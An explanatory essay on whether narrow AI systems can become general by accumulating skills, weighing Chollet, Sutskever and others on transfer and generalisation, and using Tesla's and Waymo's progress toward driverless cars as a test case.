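# Can adding capabilities to a narrow technology produce general capability?

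## What "narrow", "general" and "transfer" mean here

Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers distinguish narrow systems, which do one task or a few similar ones, from general systems, which can handle many tasks, including some they were not prepared for. A chess program is narrow. People are the usual example of a general system, although some researchers dispute this. According to *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023), every AI system in practical use was clearly narrow until very recently. A long-standing question is whether developers could produce a general system by improving narrow ones one task at a time.

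Sceptics often answer by comparing AI to a car. Adding heated seats, a parking camera, lane-keeping and a voice-operated radio lets a car do more, but it is still a car. It cannot cook dinner or draft a will, and a hundred more such features would bring it no nearer to doing either. By the same reasoning, an AI system whose developers teach it to write contracts, then read X-rays, then book flights has only gained a longer list of skills.

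Others reply that some machines did start out narrow and become general. They add that AI models differ from cars in a way that may matter a good deal, because training a model on one task often changes its performance on other tasks, while fitting a parking camera to a car doesn't affect its brakes.

A narrow technology is a machine or program designed for one task or a small family of tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) gives ranking web search results, classifying animal species and playing chess as examples. General capability is competence across a wide range of tasks, including tasks that nobody built or trained the system to do. Without that last condition, a long enough list of features would count as generality by definition.

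### Language models and their training

The AI systems in this dispute are mostly language models. A language model is a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next, one word or piece of a word at a time. It consists of a very large network of simple connected units. Developers train the network by adjusting the strengths of the connections, called weights, whenever its output is wrong, rather than writing its rules by hand.

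Pretraining is the first and largest stage. The model works through an enormous amount of text, mostly from the internet, and practises prediction on billions or trillions of examples. According to *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026), the model acquires its general capabilities at this stage.

Developers then train the model further. In supervised fine-tuning, they supply example answers and adjust the model to imitate them. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own answers, and the training procedure rewards those that pass a check, such as whether a mathematical result is correct or a program runs as it should. Sometimes the reward is based on human preferences instead. Researchers can use either method to train a model in a single field and then look for changes in another.

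Researchers use benchmarks to see whether anything has changed. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with known correct outcomes and a rule for scoring. Benchmarks are easy to repeat and the same for every system, but a high score can be misleading because, as Bengio and colleagues warn, the same questions may have been in the model's training data.

### Counting tasks, or timing the learner

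The obvious way to measure generality is to count the tasks that a system does well. Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this in their 2023 "Levels of AGI" (artificial general intelligence) framework. They defined generality as "the range of tasks for which an AI system reaches a target performance threshold", as quoted in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025). They used a separate scale for how well a system does a task, so Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, ranks very high on performance but is still narrow.

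The framework has drawn criticism for having only two grades of breadth, narrow and general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, whose objection *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports, use five levels instead, the highest of which covers the whole suite of human cognitive tasks. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song, Szegedy and colleagues require AGI to match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They test for a list of underlying mental abilities drawn from psychology, on the grounds that a system can sometimes pass a broad task by compensating for an ability it lacks.

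In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argues that counting a system's skills, however many it has, measures the wrong thing. He separates skill at a task from the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, because developers can produce skill by writing their own knowledge of the task into the program, as Deep Blue's engineers did, or by supplying unlimited training data.

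He illustrates the second method with a deliberately stupid machine, a table that stores every situation a player has met in a video game, along with a good move for each. In a new situation, the machine finds the nearest stored one and copies its move. With enough entries, it will play very well. But its ability to handle unfamiliar situations depends only on the rule for deciding which situations are "near", and adding entries doesn't change that rule.

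His real example is OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2. It trained on 45,000 years' worth of play and beat top human players. But it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release, ordinary players had found ways to beat it reliably.

Chollet instead measures intelligence by how much skill a system gains across a range of tasks, given what its makers built in, how much practice it had, and how far the test differs from that practice. If two systems have the same built-in knowledge and the same practice on tasks that neither they nor their developers knew in advance, the one that ends up more skilled counts as more intelligent.

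Chollet also grades systems by how much novelty they can handle. A program that plays noughts and crosses by listing every position meets nothing new. A classifier that sorts unseen photographs of cats and dogs shows "local" generalisation. A robot that could make coffee in a stranger's kitchen would show "broad" generalisation. People show "extreme" generalisation, which extends to entirely new tasks. In 2019 he put the neural networks of the day at the local level.

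Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in the forum post *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*, estimates how much faster a person learns the strategy game StarCraft II than AlphaStar, a DeepMind system. AlphaStar needed 60,000 years of play against itself to reach the game's top league, after first learning from records of human games. Bouchard assumes that a human professional practises 16 hours a day from birth to the age of 35, about 23 years in total, and still finds that the person learned more than 2,500 times faster. Because 16 hours a day is all of a person's waking time, the 23 years include whatever the player learned from the rest of life and leave out only what evolution supplied.

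Both measures can make a system look more general than it is. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that performance-based definitions can be so loose that existing systems trivially pass. Chollet's approach, by contrast, risks being too narrow, because he tests it with the ARC benchmarks, a family of abstract puzzles, and a high score may show little more than aptitude for those puzzles. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence, but doubts that such a broad concept reduces to it.

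The choice of measure matters a great deal for the car argument. If generality is a count of tasks, each added function makes a narrow machine slightly more general, and enough additions would eventually make it general. On Chollet's measure, the same additions may not make it any more general. He says that general abilities let people master chess, but that "there is no clear path from the specific to the general".

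Chollet distinguishes between a system that learns and the "skill program" it produces. For example, a method for training networks to play games belongs to the learning system, while a trained network that can play one game is a skill program. David Mathers, replying to Bouchard, similarly observes that learning techniques look more general than many of the systems they produce, since much the same methods work for images, language, the board game Go and proteins. Someone who says AI has become more general may mean the methods or the systems they produce, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the other.

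### Whether people are general

Both measures use people as the model of generality. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, argue that this is a mistake. They think evolution fitted people for a narrow range of tasks that mattered to survival, and that people feel general only because they can't see their own blind spots. Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, who is widely regarded as the best chess player in history but is much worse than a program that isn't particularly hard to write.

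Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. He argued that a brain can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that no brain has enough time, memory or data, so a person can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

The reply seems right, but its chess example is weak. Losing to a computer shows that human skill at chess is limited, but a claim about breadth needs evidence that humans can do only a few kinds of task. Chollet gives better examples. People are almost perfect at finding short routes through a handful of points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest mechanical rules. They can pack shapes in two dimensions, less well in three, and effectively not at all in four.

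The two sides agree on most of the facts. Chollet concludes that generality is a matter of degree, and that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense, relative to the tasks people care about. Goldfeder and colleagues call limited generality a contradiction in terms and would drop the word "general". But like Chollet, they would judge a system by how fast it learns new tasks, and they reject checklists of skills. The car question is only whether a machine's range could widen to something like the human one, so it doesn't require universal intelligence.

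Even specialists differ on what counts as narrow or general. Goldfeder and colleagues treat AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, as the archetype of successful specialisation. Bengio and colleagues list a later version, AlphaFold 3, among general-purpose systems, because scientists can adapt such models to related tasks.

### Four routes from narrow to general

A narrow machine might lead to a general one in at least four ways, and arguments about the car tend to run them together.

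The car argument is an objection to accumulation as a route to general capability. In accumulation, a machine gains one function after another, and each function is useful only for its own task. A pocketknife with a blade, a corkscrew, a file and a pair of scissors does four jobs, but adding the corkscrew does not improve the blade.

Transfer is a change in performance on one task that results from training on another. A Spanish speaker learns Italian faster than someone who knows no related language. This is positive transfer because the earlier learning helps, and near transfer because the two tasks are similar. If learning Spanish improved the speaker's algebra, that would be far transfer. Transfer is negative when the earlier training makes performance worse, as when a driver from France looks the wrong way at a junction in Britain.

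With language models, it is easy to mistake accumulation for transfer. Bouchard complains that when a model can do more because it trained on more, "that's not generalization, that's just training". This is why it is important to use out-of-domain tests, which come from a field that the training in question did not cover. Earlier training may still have covered that field. If a model improves on legal questions after extra training in mathematics, the mathematics may well be the cause, but the model's pretraining already included a great deal of law.

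A threshold is a point at which adding one function makes a new class of tasks possible. An old mobile phone could make calls, do arithmetic and play one built-in game. Once phones could install new programs, they could do anything someone wrote a program for. Someone still has to write each program, so whether such a phone counts as general depends on how much of the work a general machine is expected to do itself.

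In indirect construction, people use a narrow machine to help build a more general one, and the narrow machine itself doesn't change. A soldering iron only melts solder, yet people use soldering irons to build computers. Similarly, AI systems with limited abilities could help researchers design quite different and more general ones. Bengio and colleagues mention AI that speeds up AI research as one way progress could accelerate dramatically before 2030.

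Evidence about one route may have no bearing on another. The record of driver-assistance features in cars is evidence about accumulation, and the history of the computer is mostly about thresholds. Studies of human practice concern transfer, as do experiments that train a language model in one field and test it in others. Statistics across many models can show that skills rise together, but not which route produced the pattern. Forecasts about automated AI research largely concern indirect construction. Someone could therefore accept that accumulation never makes a car general and still expect general AI by another route.

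### How much a small spillover matters

Transfer deserves particular attention because small gains on many other tasks can add up. Suppose there are 1,000 tasks, and each improvement adds 10 points to the score on its own task and *s* points to the score on each of the other 999. One improvement then raises the average score by (10 + 999*s*) / 1,000 points.

If *s* is zero, which is pure accumulation, the average rises by 0.01 point. If *s* is 0.1, a hundredth of the direct gain, the average rises by about 0.11 point, eleven times as much, and nearly all of the rise comes from tasks nobody was trying to improve. If *s* is −0.01, the losses on other tasks add up to 9.99 points and almost exactly cancel the direct gain.

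Now suppose developers make 1,000 improvements, one for each task, and there is one more task they never work on. Assume for simplicity that scores have no upper limit and that *s* stays constant.

| Spillover *s* | Rise in the average from one improvement | Rise in the average after 1,000 improvements | Change on a task nobody trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.1 | about 0.11 | about 110 | +100 |
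| −0.01 | 0.00001 | 0.01 | −10 |

The last column comes closest to measuring general capability as defined above. With no spillover, a thousand successful improvements leave performance on the untouched task unchanged, as the car argument implies. The untouched task gains almost as much as the others when the spillover is a tenth of a point.

Real spillovers vary in size and sign. They are presumably larger between similar tasks, and Goldfeder and colleagues note that training on several tasks together tends to help when the tasks share an underlying structure and can hurt when they compete for the model's limited capacity. Intuition is a poor guide to effects this small, so researchers have to measure them. But if a model gets about half the questions right on a 1,000-question benchmark, its score will vary by about 1.6 points depending on which questions the test happens to include. A spillover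 of 0.1 point would be too small to detect on one benchmark and would show up only in an average over a great many tests, most of them in fields that the training never covered.

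## The analogies used on both sides, and what each assumes

### The monkey and the moon

The doubt behind the car comparison goes back to the 1960s, when the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel objected to AI researchers presenting programs that did something limited as a first step towards general intelligence. He called this the "first-step fallacy". In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021) quotes the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who described it as the belief that AI lies at the end of a continuous path and that even a trivial improvement to a program is progress along it. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards a moon landing.

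In the tree-climbing analogy, a monkey at the top of a 30-metre tree is closer to the moon by less than a ten-millionth of the distance. The main problem, though, is that the tree ends, and after that a better climber can only look for a taller tree. Getting to the moon takes a rocket, and climbing doesn't help anyone build one. Chris Urmson, who once led Google's self-driving car project, similarly compared driver-assistance features to jumping in the hope of one day flying.

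The analogy of climbing a tree to reach the moon shows that success on a limited task is not, by itself, evidence that the same approach will lead to general intelligence. Calling that success a first step assumes that there is a path and that the approach is on it. This is a point of logic, so it holds whatever AI turns out to be like. The analogy does not show that the approach is bound to fail. That conclusion would require knowing that narrow methods have a limit, as climbing trees does. People know that climbing trees won't get them to the moon because they know how tall trees grow and what a moon landing requires, but nobody knows as much about general intelligence.

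Mitchell gives a reason to expect AI's methods to reach a limit. She notes that people described Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering program Watson and OpenAI's language model GPT-3 as steps towards something much bigger. Following Dreyfus, she names common sense as the obstacle they overlooked. By common sense she means roughly what infants know about space, time, cause and effect, objects and other people, plus the ability to form abstract concepts and draw analogies.

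Her historical example is the expert system, a type of program popular in the 1980s that followed rules specialists had written down about their field. These programs failed in unfamiliar situations because the specialists also relied on knowledge they weren't aware of and so never wrote down. If every narrow program lacks this knowledge, a larger collection of them will lack it too.

That is a claim about how AI systems work, and the monkey analogy is not evidence for it. Mitchell's own evidence dates from 2021. She notes that machines often failed to apply what they had learned to new contexts, and that transfer was still an open problem. She also says researchers disagreed about whether larger networks and more data would be enough.

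Mitchell also counts it as a fallacy to think that progress in one domain is ultimately progress towards general AI, according to *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), a report on a workshop where she spoke. A forum post, *Review of "Why AI is Harder Than We Think"*, agrees that the first-step fallacy is real but argues that narrow progress often spreads a little. Once programmers had solved chess, they could fairly easily apply the same techniques to other problems that involve searching branching sequences of moves. The post cites DeepMind's quick progress from AlphaGo, which played Go, to MuZero, which learned several kinds of game.

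In *Future of AI*, a chapter of *Deep Learning with Python*, Chollet describes the chess case less generously, saying that Deep Blue's method could not generalise beyond similar board games. The two descriptions are compatible, because engineers applied search methods to neighbouring problems, while Deep Blue itself never learned anything outside chess. The example shows that narrow work can help with other problems, but leaves open whether it helps with tasks unlike board games, such as drafting a will.

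The forum post also argues that GPT-3 was already somewhat general. Using an admittedly crude rule of thumb, it puts a chess program at 0.001% of general intelligence and GPT-3 at 1%, which places GPT-3 a factor of 100 below general intelligence and a factor of 1,000 above the chess program. But this arithmetic assumes that all three lie on a single scale, which Dreyfus and Mitchell deny, and it could also assign the monkey in the tree a percentage of the way to the moon.

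A better argument for the same conclusion is that GPT-3 could often pick up a simple task from a few examples in its prompt, with no further training, which looks like a modest ability to acquire skills. Chollet instead thinks that a language model memorises millions of small text-processing programs during training, and that the examples merely help it retrieve one. To settle this, researchers would have to test models on tasks they could not have memorised.

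### Roads and road builders

The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* reports that Chollet compares skill to travelling on an existing road network, and intelligence to building roads to new destinations. A new road helps people travel between the places it joins, but even a dense network doesn't build the next road. That takes a construction company. In an AI system, the road network is the trained model and the construction company is the training method. The analogy doesn't depend on a particular obstacle such as common sense.

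In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, François Chollet argued that "generality is not specificity scaled up." There are infinitely many possible tasks, he reasoned, so a system trained on millions of them has still covered practically none. The world also keeps changing, so some of tomorrow's tasks can't be in today's training data. He concluded that no fixed stock of skills is enough, and that a general system needs the ability to make new ones.

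The point about infinity is weaker than it looks, because the tasks people care about resemble one another. Chollet himself makes this point in his "kaleidoscope hypothesis", which holds that the world's apparent variety comes from endless new combinations of a fairly small number of elements. If he is right, a system with a finite stock of pieces could handle an enormous range of tasks, provided it can recombine them. His main complaint about language models was that they couldn't recombine what they knew to solve new problems.

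Patel objected that people need a lot of drilling too. A baby can't learn mathematics just by being shown the axioms of set theory, and children spend years on repetitive exercises in algebra and geometry. Chollet accepted that reasoning needs memory and knowledge, just as the construction crews in the analogy need existing roads to drive their lorries on.

Chollet has proposed an AI system that would keep a library of reusable pieces, assemble them into a program for each new problem, and add any useful new piece to the library afterwards. Each solved problem could then make later ones easier. He therefore accepts that skills can help one another, but denies that accumulating them will produce something that can build new skills.

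The analogy makes this plausible because roads and construction companies are so different. Skills and intelligence are harder to separate in a mind or a neural network. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts Chollet's distinction between skills and the intelligence that creates them, but counts intelligence as a skill too. If that's right, training might improve intelligence as it does other skills. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) also separates the process of intelligence from its products, but observes that practice changes the practitioner. Someone who spends months discarding failed models, for example, may become a better scientist.

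### Two programming students

In Patel's November 2025 interview *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, used a human example to try to explain why AI models did so well on hard tests but made baffling mistakes in ordinary work. A model might fix one programming error but introduce another, then bring back the first when the user pointed out the second.

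Sutskever asked Patel to imagine two students. The first practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, works through all the problems, memorises the techniques and becomes one of the best. The second practises for perhaps 100 hours and also does very well. Patel agreed that the second would probably have the better career. Sutskever said that AI models resemble the first student, only more so, because developers collect every competition problem they can find and then generate variations to train on.

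The story is persuasive, but it doesn't separate practice from talent. Anyone who gets that good in 100 hours was probably exceptional already. Patel asked what that student had been doing before the 100 hours, and Sutskever replied that such people have "it". If so, "it" may explain the better career, and the story doesn't show that the other student's extra 9,900 hours were useless outside competitions. The relevant comparison is between the same student with and without the extra practice.

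For the story to apply to AI, a model must also resemble a student who has done little except practise for competitions. But a language model has already been pretrained when this practice starts. Patel suggested that pretraining might already provide the equivalent of the 10,000 hours of practice, since the text contains so much of the relevant material. Sutskever answered that he didn't think pretraining had a human counterpart. He added that a 15-year-old has seen only a tiny fraction of the data a model has and knows much less, but knows it more deeply. This difference is a reason to doubt that models learn as well as people do. It also makes it harder to predict a model's gains from practice based on a student's.

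Sutskever said that AI companies have teams that produce new environments for reinforcement learning, each with its own tasks and checks, and add them to the training mix. He suspected that these teams often take their ideas from the tests they want the next model to do well on. Patel thought developers could respond either by adding environments until they had covered good judgement as well as programming competitions, or by looking for a way to make training in one environment improve performance in others.

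Sutskever thinks current models generalise dramatically worse than people, but he takes the human ability to learn as proof that machines can generalise better.

### Evolution

People who expect general ability to come from narrow training often point to evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever helped animals to survive and reproduce. It never selected for skill at rocketry, yet it produced brains that could work out how to reach the moon. If such a simple criterion led to general intelligence, perhaps a simple training goal could too.

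This complicates Stuart Dreyfus's monkey analogy, since the people who landed on the moon did descend from tree-climbing primates. Selection, rather than practice at climbing, changed the climbers' descendants over tens of millions of years until some of them could do quite different things. Whether the early climbers were on the way to the moon depends on whether one considers their climbing skill or the process that was changing the animals.

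Survival is a single criterion, but it involves many tasks. An animal has to find food, avoid predators and deal with rivals, often in conditions its ancestors never met. Chollet thinks this variety made brains general, though he acknowledges that he is speculating. In his account, early brains ran fixed programs that linked what an animal sensed to what it did, and insect brains still work that way. He told Patel that in a static and predictable world, evolution would have found the perfect fixed program and written it into our genes. But animals with complicated lives kept running into situations that no inherited program covered, so selection favoured brains that could work out new behaviour.

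If Chollet is right, evolution is a good precedent for training on a simple goal in situations too varied to memorise, but a poor one for training on one fixed task. In the 1970s, the AI pioneer Allen Newell proposed chess as a grand goal for the field because people seemed to need perception, reasoning, memory and study to play it well, and a machine presumably would too. As *Deep Learning with Python* recounts, it was easier to build a machine that could only play chess. Chollet concludes that engineers who optimise one measure of success will succeed on that measure at the expense of everything it leaves out.

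Pretraining falls in between. Its goal is narrow, but the text covers a large part of what people think and do. In his interview with Patel, Sutskever said that pretraining is meant to play the role of both evolution and childhood, but that evolution may have an advantage. He recalled a man who stopped feeling emotions after brain damage. The man remained articulate and could solve little puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever suspects that evolution gave people a built-in sense of how well they are doing, and he isn't sure that a model could get the same thing from text.

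He also argued that the human ability to learn is general. People could have evolved specific aptitudes for seeing and moving, which their ancestors had needed for hundreds of millions of years, but hardly for mathematics or programming, which are far too recent. Since people learn those well too, he inferred that they have a better way of learning in general. This supports the claim that selection on old problems can produce a learner that copes with new ones.

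The analogy with human evolution doesn't show how often natural selection produces general intelligence. Chollet thinks that intelligence evolved several times, including in apes, octopuses and ravens, but many species have done well without it, and only one has gone to the moon. The moon landing took thousands of people and centuries of recorded physics, so part of the achievement is due to writing and teaching rather than to the brain's evolution.

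### The telephone

Mobile phones are a more familiar example on the same side. People now use them to edit films, manage bank accounts and find their way around unfamiliar cities. In the 1990s, when manufacturers were adding address books and alarm clocks, a sceptic could have said that a phone with more features is still a phone.

Phones became general-purpose devices when they gained the ability to install new programs, not by accumulating early features. The alarm clock, for example, did not improve the address book. Phones could run new programs because they already contained a processor, which can carry out any program within the limits of its speed and memory. One could equally describe the change as a small computer gaining a telephone. Modern cars also contain many processors, but manufacturers restrict most of them to particular jobs.

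The phone shows that a device can outgrow its original purpose. Using it as an argument about AI also requires assuming that AI systems contain something like the phone's processor, or that developers will add one.

Chollet's account of his ARC puzzles contains a possible example. Between 2019 and 2025, developers scaled up basic language models about 50,000-fold, but their scores on the original puzzles rose only from 0% to about 10%. In December 2024, OpenAI previewed o3, a model that reasons about each problem before answering. It scored 76% at about $200 per puzzle, and 88% at more than $20,000 per puzzle. Earlier that year, Chollet had told Patel that he was "pretty skeptical" that a language model would reach 80% within a year.

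Chollet attributed the jump to o3's ability to adapt while working on a problem, and he saw in it the first signs of genuine fluid intelligence, the ability to handle unfamiliar problems. He also noted that o3 still failed many puzzles that people found easy. Installing programs made a whole class of new tasks possible on phones. A sudden gain on one family of puzzles doesn't show a comparable change in AI, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that developers can only add one skill at a time.

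### What the parts share

Manufacturers kept adding functions to both cars and phones, with very different results. Understanding why a car's added parts don't improve one another helps show which of the two AI resembles.

Improving a car's parking camera does nothing for its brakes, mainly because each has its own hardware and control program. Good engineers keep such systems separate so that a fault in one doesn't spread to another. Where car parts do share something, an addition can help. Carmakers fitted wheel-speed sensors for anti-lock brakes and later used the same sensors for stability control, which helps to prevent skids. The car argument therefore depends on the usually unstated assumption that each function runs on its own machinery.

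This premise is false for a language model in the most obvious sense. The same network handles contracts, recipes and algebra using many of the same weights, so training it on algebra changes weights that it also uses for contracts. The reason for expecting no spillover in a car therefore doesn't apply, though the spillover could still be negative or too small to matter.

The skills may remain largely separate even though they share weights. Chollet's picture of millions of memorised programs is close to this, and so is his lookup table for video games, in which thousands of entries sit in one machine without improving one another. In his best example, ChatGPT would say for a few months after its release that 10 kilos of steel weighed the same as one kilo of feathers, because the internet is full of a similar trick question about one kilo of each. Fixing such failures was much like adding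 features to a car. According to *Deep Learning with Python*, developers patched them one at a time, and small changes to the wording could make even the patched questions fail again.

Another possibility is that the skills draw on common procedures. In his interview with Chollet, Patel suggested that larger models learn more general ways of reasoning. He cited a test in which Google gave its Gemini 1.5 model a grammar book and a dictionary for a language with fewer than 200 living speakers. Patel said that the language was not in the pretraining data and that the model could still translate into it. If so, the model must have applied something it had learned from other languages. This is better evidence of transfer than success on a familiar test, although translating between other languages is a fairly similar task.

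Sutskever has remarked that more pretraining makes a model better at everything, "more or less uniformly". Pretraining text covers almost everything, so a model could improve in this way either because each subject helps the others (transfer) or because developers have given it more text on each subject (accumulation on a very large scale). The remark therefore does not settle the matter in Patel's favour.

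Shared machinery can also do harm, because training a network for one purpose might well make it worse at another. One of Sutskever's guesses about why the model kept reintroducing old errors was that reinforcement learning makes models "a little too single-minded and narrowly focused". Improving a car's parking camera could hardly make its brakes worse.

Learning one task could affect a model's other abilities in different ways. Training on algebra might improve its physics, make no difference to its work on contracts and slightly worsen its poetry. Comparing AI with cars, phones, students or monkeys won't reveal which effect to expect, because none of them is a network whose weights change when it is trained on a new task. Researchers have to train a model on algebra alone and then test it on the other tasks.

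## Vehicles: what added driver-assistance features have led to

The car is a test case as well as an analogy, because its nature is less settled than the car argument implies. For more than a decade, companies have been trying to get from cars that help a driver to cars that need no driver, and they disagreed early on about whether steadily improving driver assistance would get them there.

Engineers describe the difference with a scale from SAE International, a standards body. At Level 2, the software steers and controls the speed, but a person has to watch the road and take over when necessary. At Level 4, the software does all the driving within certain areas or conditions, without supervision from anyone in the car. The scale describes the division of labour rather than the quality of the software, so a company can run much the same program at Level 2 in one city and Level 4 in another.

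### Urmson's three reasons

In a 2015 TED talk, Chris Urmson, then at Google, made his remark about jumping in order to fly. According to the transcript on Digitalcast, he was arguing against the "conventional wisdom" that engineers could keep improving driver assistance until cars could drive themselves, and he gave three reasons.

One problem is that drivers stop paying attention. In 2013, Google lent its test cars to 100 employees from outside the project and told them to keep watching the road. While travelling at 65 miles per hour on a freeway, one man noticed that his phone was running low, turned round to fetch a laptop and a cable from the back seat, and plugged the phone in. Chris Urmson, who led the project, concluded that drivers become less reliable as the technology improves.

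His second reason was how often the software has to be right. American drivers make a mistake that causes an accident about once every 100,000 miles, he said, so an emergency-braking system is only needed about that often. It is worth having even if it prevents only half of those accidents. A self-driving system makes about ten decisions a second, or roughly 1,000 per mile, which is 100 million over 100,000 miles. Urmson compared the gap to the difference between his running speed and the speed of light, and thought closing it would take different technology, including more sensors.

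The figure of 100 million exaggerates the difficulty. Decisions a tenth of a second apart are nearly the same decision, and a good one can often correct the bad one before it. But Urmson was right that a supervisor hides a system's failures. Suppose a driver has to intervene once every 1,000 miles, and each failure would otherwise end in an accident. The car is pleasant to own if the driver is attentive, but without a driver, its software would have to be 100 times more reliable to match Urmson's figure for people.

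The third reason was uncertainty. When a pedestrian might step into the road, a driver-assistance system can't brake on suspicion, because nobody would buy a car that kept braking for no reason. A self-driving car can slow down to get a better view. It also has to handle rare events by itself. Waymo's *Scenes from the street, June 2015* (2015), a note that Google's project published about the talk, mentions people running red lights and "close encounters of the bird kind", which refers to a woman in an electric wheelchair chasing a duck around the road.

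Inattention makes the intermediate stages dangerous, but it doesn't make Level 4 unreachable, because a car at that level no longer depends on anyone's attention. So only the second and third reasons are relevant to whether improving driver assistance can produce a self-driving car.

### The opposite plan

Tesla followed the conventional wisdom. In 2015 it released Autopilot, which kept a car in its lane and at a safe distance from the car in front. Over the next few years, it added features that changed lanes automatically, responded to traffic lights and, under the name Full Self-Driving (FSD), drove on city streets. All of these features were Level 2, so the driver had to supervise them. Customers paid for the cameras and computers, and their cars supplied recordings of real driving. Tesla planned to drop the supervision requirement once the software was good enough.

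Google's project, which became the company Waymo in 2016, aimed directly for Level 4. It used cameras, radar, detailed maps and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Waymo also planned to expand in steps, but by adding places rather than features. It got cars to do all the driving in one small area before moving on to others, whereas Tesla offered partial help almost everywhere.

For years, Tesla seemed to bear out Urmson's view that improving driver assistance wouldn't produce a self-driving car. In 2016, its chief executive, Elon Musk, promised that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, but it didn't. There was also evidence for Urmson's point about attention. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States because the road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), had found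 the cars' checks on drivers' attention inadequate. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes further deaths in NHTSA's records, though redactions make it hard to tell what happened.

By contrast, Tesla's own figures show fewer serious collisions per mile with supervised FSD than with manual driving. Tesla Mag's *Une collision grave tous les 9,7 millions de km* reports that Teslas using supervised FSD in North America drove 9.48 billion miles in a year and had 1,579 collisions serious enough to set off an airbag or similar device, or one per 6 million miles. Teslas driven manually, with safety aids such as automatic braking switched on, had one per 2 million miles.

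Drivers choose when to use FSD and may choose easier roads, so the software may not account for the whole difference. Still, if inattention were as harmful as Urmson feared, the record would probably be worse. The figures measure a person and the software driving together, so they are weak evidence about whether the software could drive alone.

### Where the cars drive with nobody supervising

Both companies now carry passengers in cars with nobody at the wheel. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports that Waymo opened its service to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September 2026, bringing it to 14 cities. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, calculates from the state regulator's data that Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone that month, although it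 drove nearly half of its miles there without a passenger.

Tesla started its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with safety monitors in the cars, and began to remove them in January 2026. By November, it was offering rides 24 hours a day in eight cities in Texas and Florida, according to the Indian newspaper Amar Ujala (2026). In the San Francisco Bay Area, the cars still carry monitors because California permits require them, according to Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026). Some of Tesla's robotaxis are now Cybercabs, two-seaters with no steering wheel or pedals.

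Tesla's cars had driven 380,000 miles without a monitor by late July, a million by early September and 3.1 million by 18 October. On 2 December Tesla claimed 10 million "autonomous" miles, but Kothari points out in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that the total may include supervised driving. Waymo's cars had driven 220.6 million miles without a human driver by the end of March.

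On 17 November, Texas's register of driverless cars listed 1,507 Tesla vehicles and 1,321 Waymo vehicles, according to Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026). Registered cars aren't necessarily carrying passengers, so miles driven are a better guide to how much they are used. Lambert's *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (2026) found that Tesla's robotaxis drove more miles than Waymo's in Austin for one week in October, while Waymo's still drove seven times as many miles as Tesla's nationally.

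### What the crash figures can show

On its safety page, Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers on similar streets in the same areas. The last column of the table shows how many crashes would be expected at the human rates over Tesla's 3.1 million miles.

| Type of crash | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo, per million miles | Expected from human drivers in 3.1 million miles |
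|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.91 | 0.71 | about 12 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.68 | 0.30 | about 5 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.23 | 0.01 | about 0.7 |

Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault, and its injury rate is well below that of human drivers in all five areas it analyses. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, reached a similar conclusion in a separate study that included only crashes a human driver would probably have had to report to the police. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* gives a crash rate 68% below the human rate over about 50 million driverless miles.

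The comparison is imperfect. Robotaxi companies must report even slight bumps, while people often don't report accidents, so Waymo raises the human injury figure to account for unreported crashes. ArenaEV's *Autonomous EVs outperform human drivers according to Waymo safety data* notes that the human average also includes old cars without modern safety equipment. Fortune (2026) quotes David Zipper of the MIT Mobility Initiative as saying that nobody yet knows whether a robotaxi trip is more likely to end in a crash than an equivalent human one. That seems fair for minor crashes, since people leave so many unreported, but it is harder to maintain for crashes that injure someone, where the gap is more than fivefold.

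Tesla's record is much harder to judge. In its safety report, summarised in Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026), Tesla claims that its driverless cars travelled 3.1 million miles without injuring anyone, setting off an airbag or hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. It estimates that human drivers would have caused 9.1 injury crashes over the same distance. By that estimate, cars only as safe as human drivers would have about a one in 9,000 chance of causing none.

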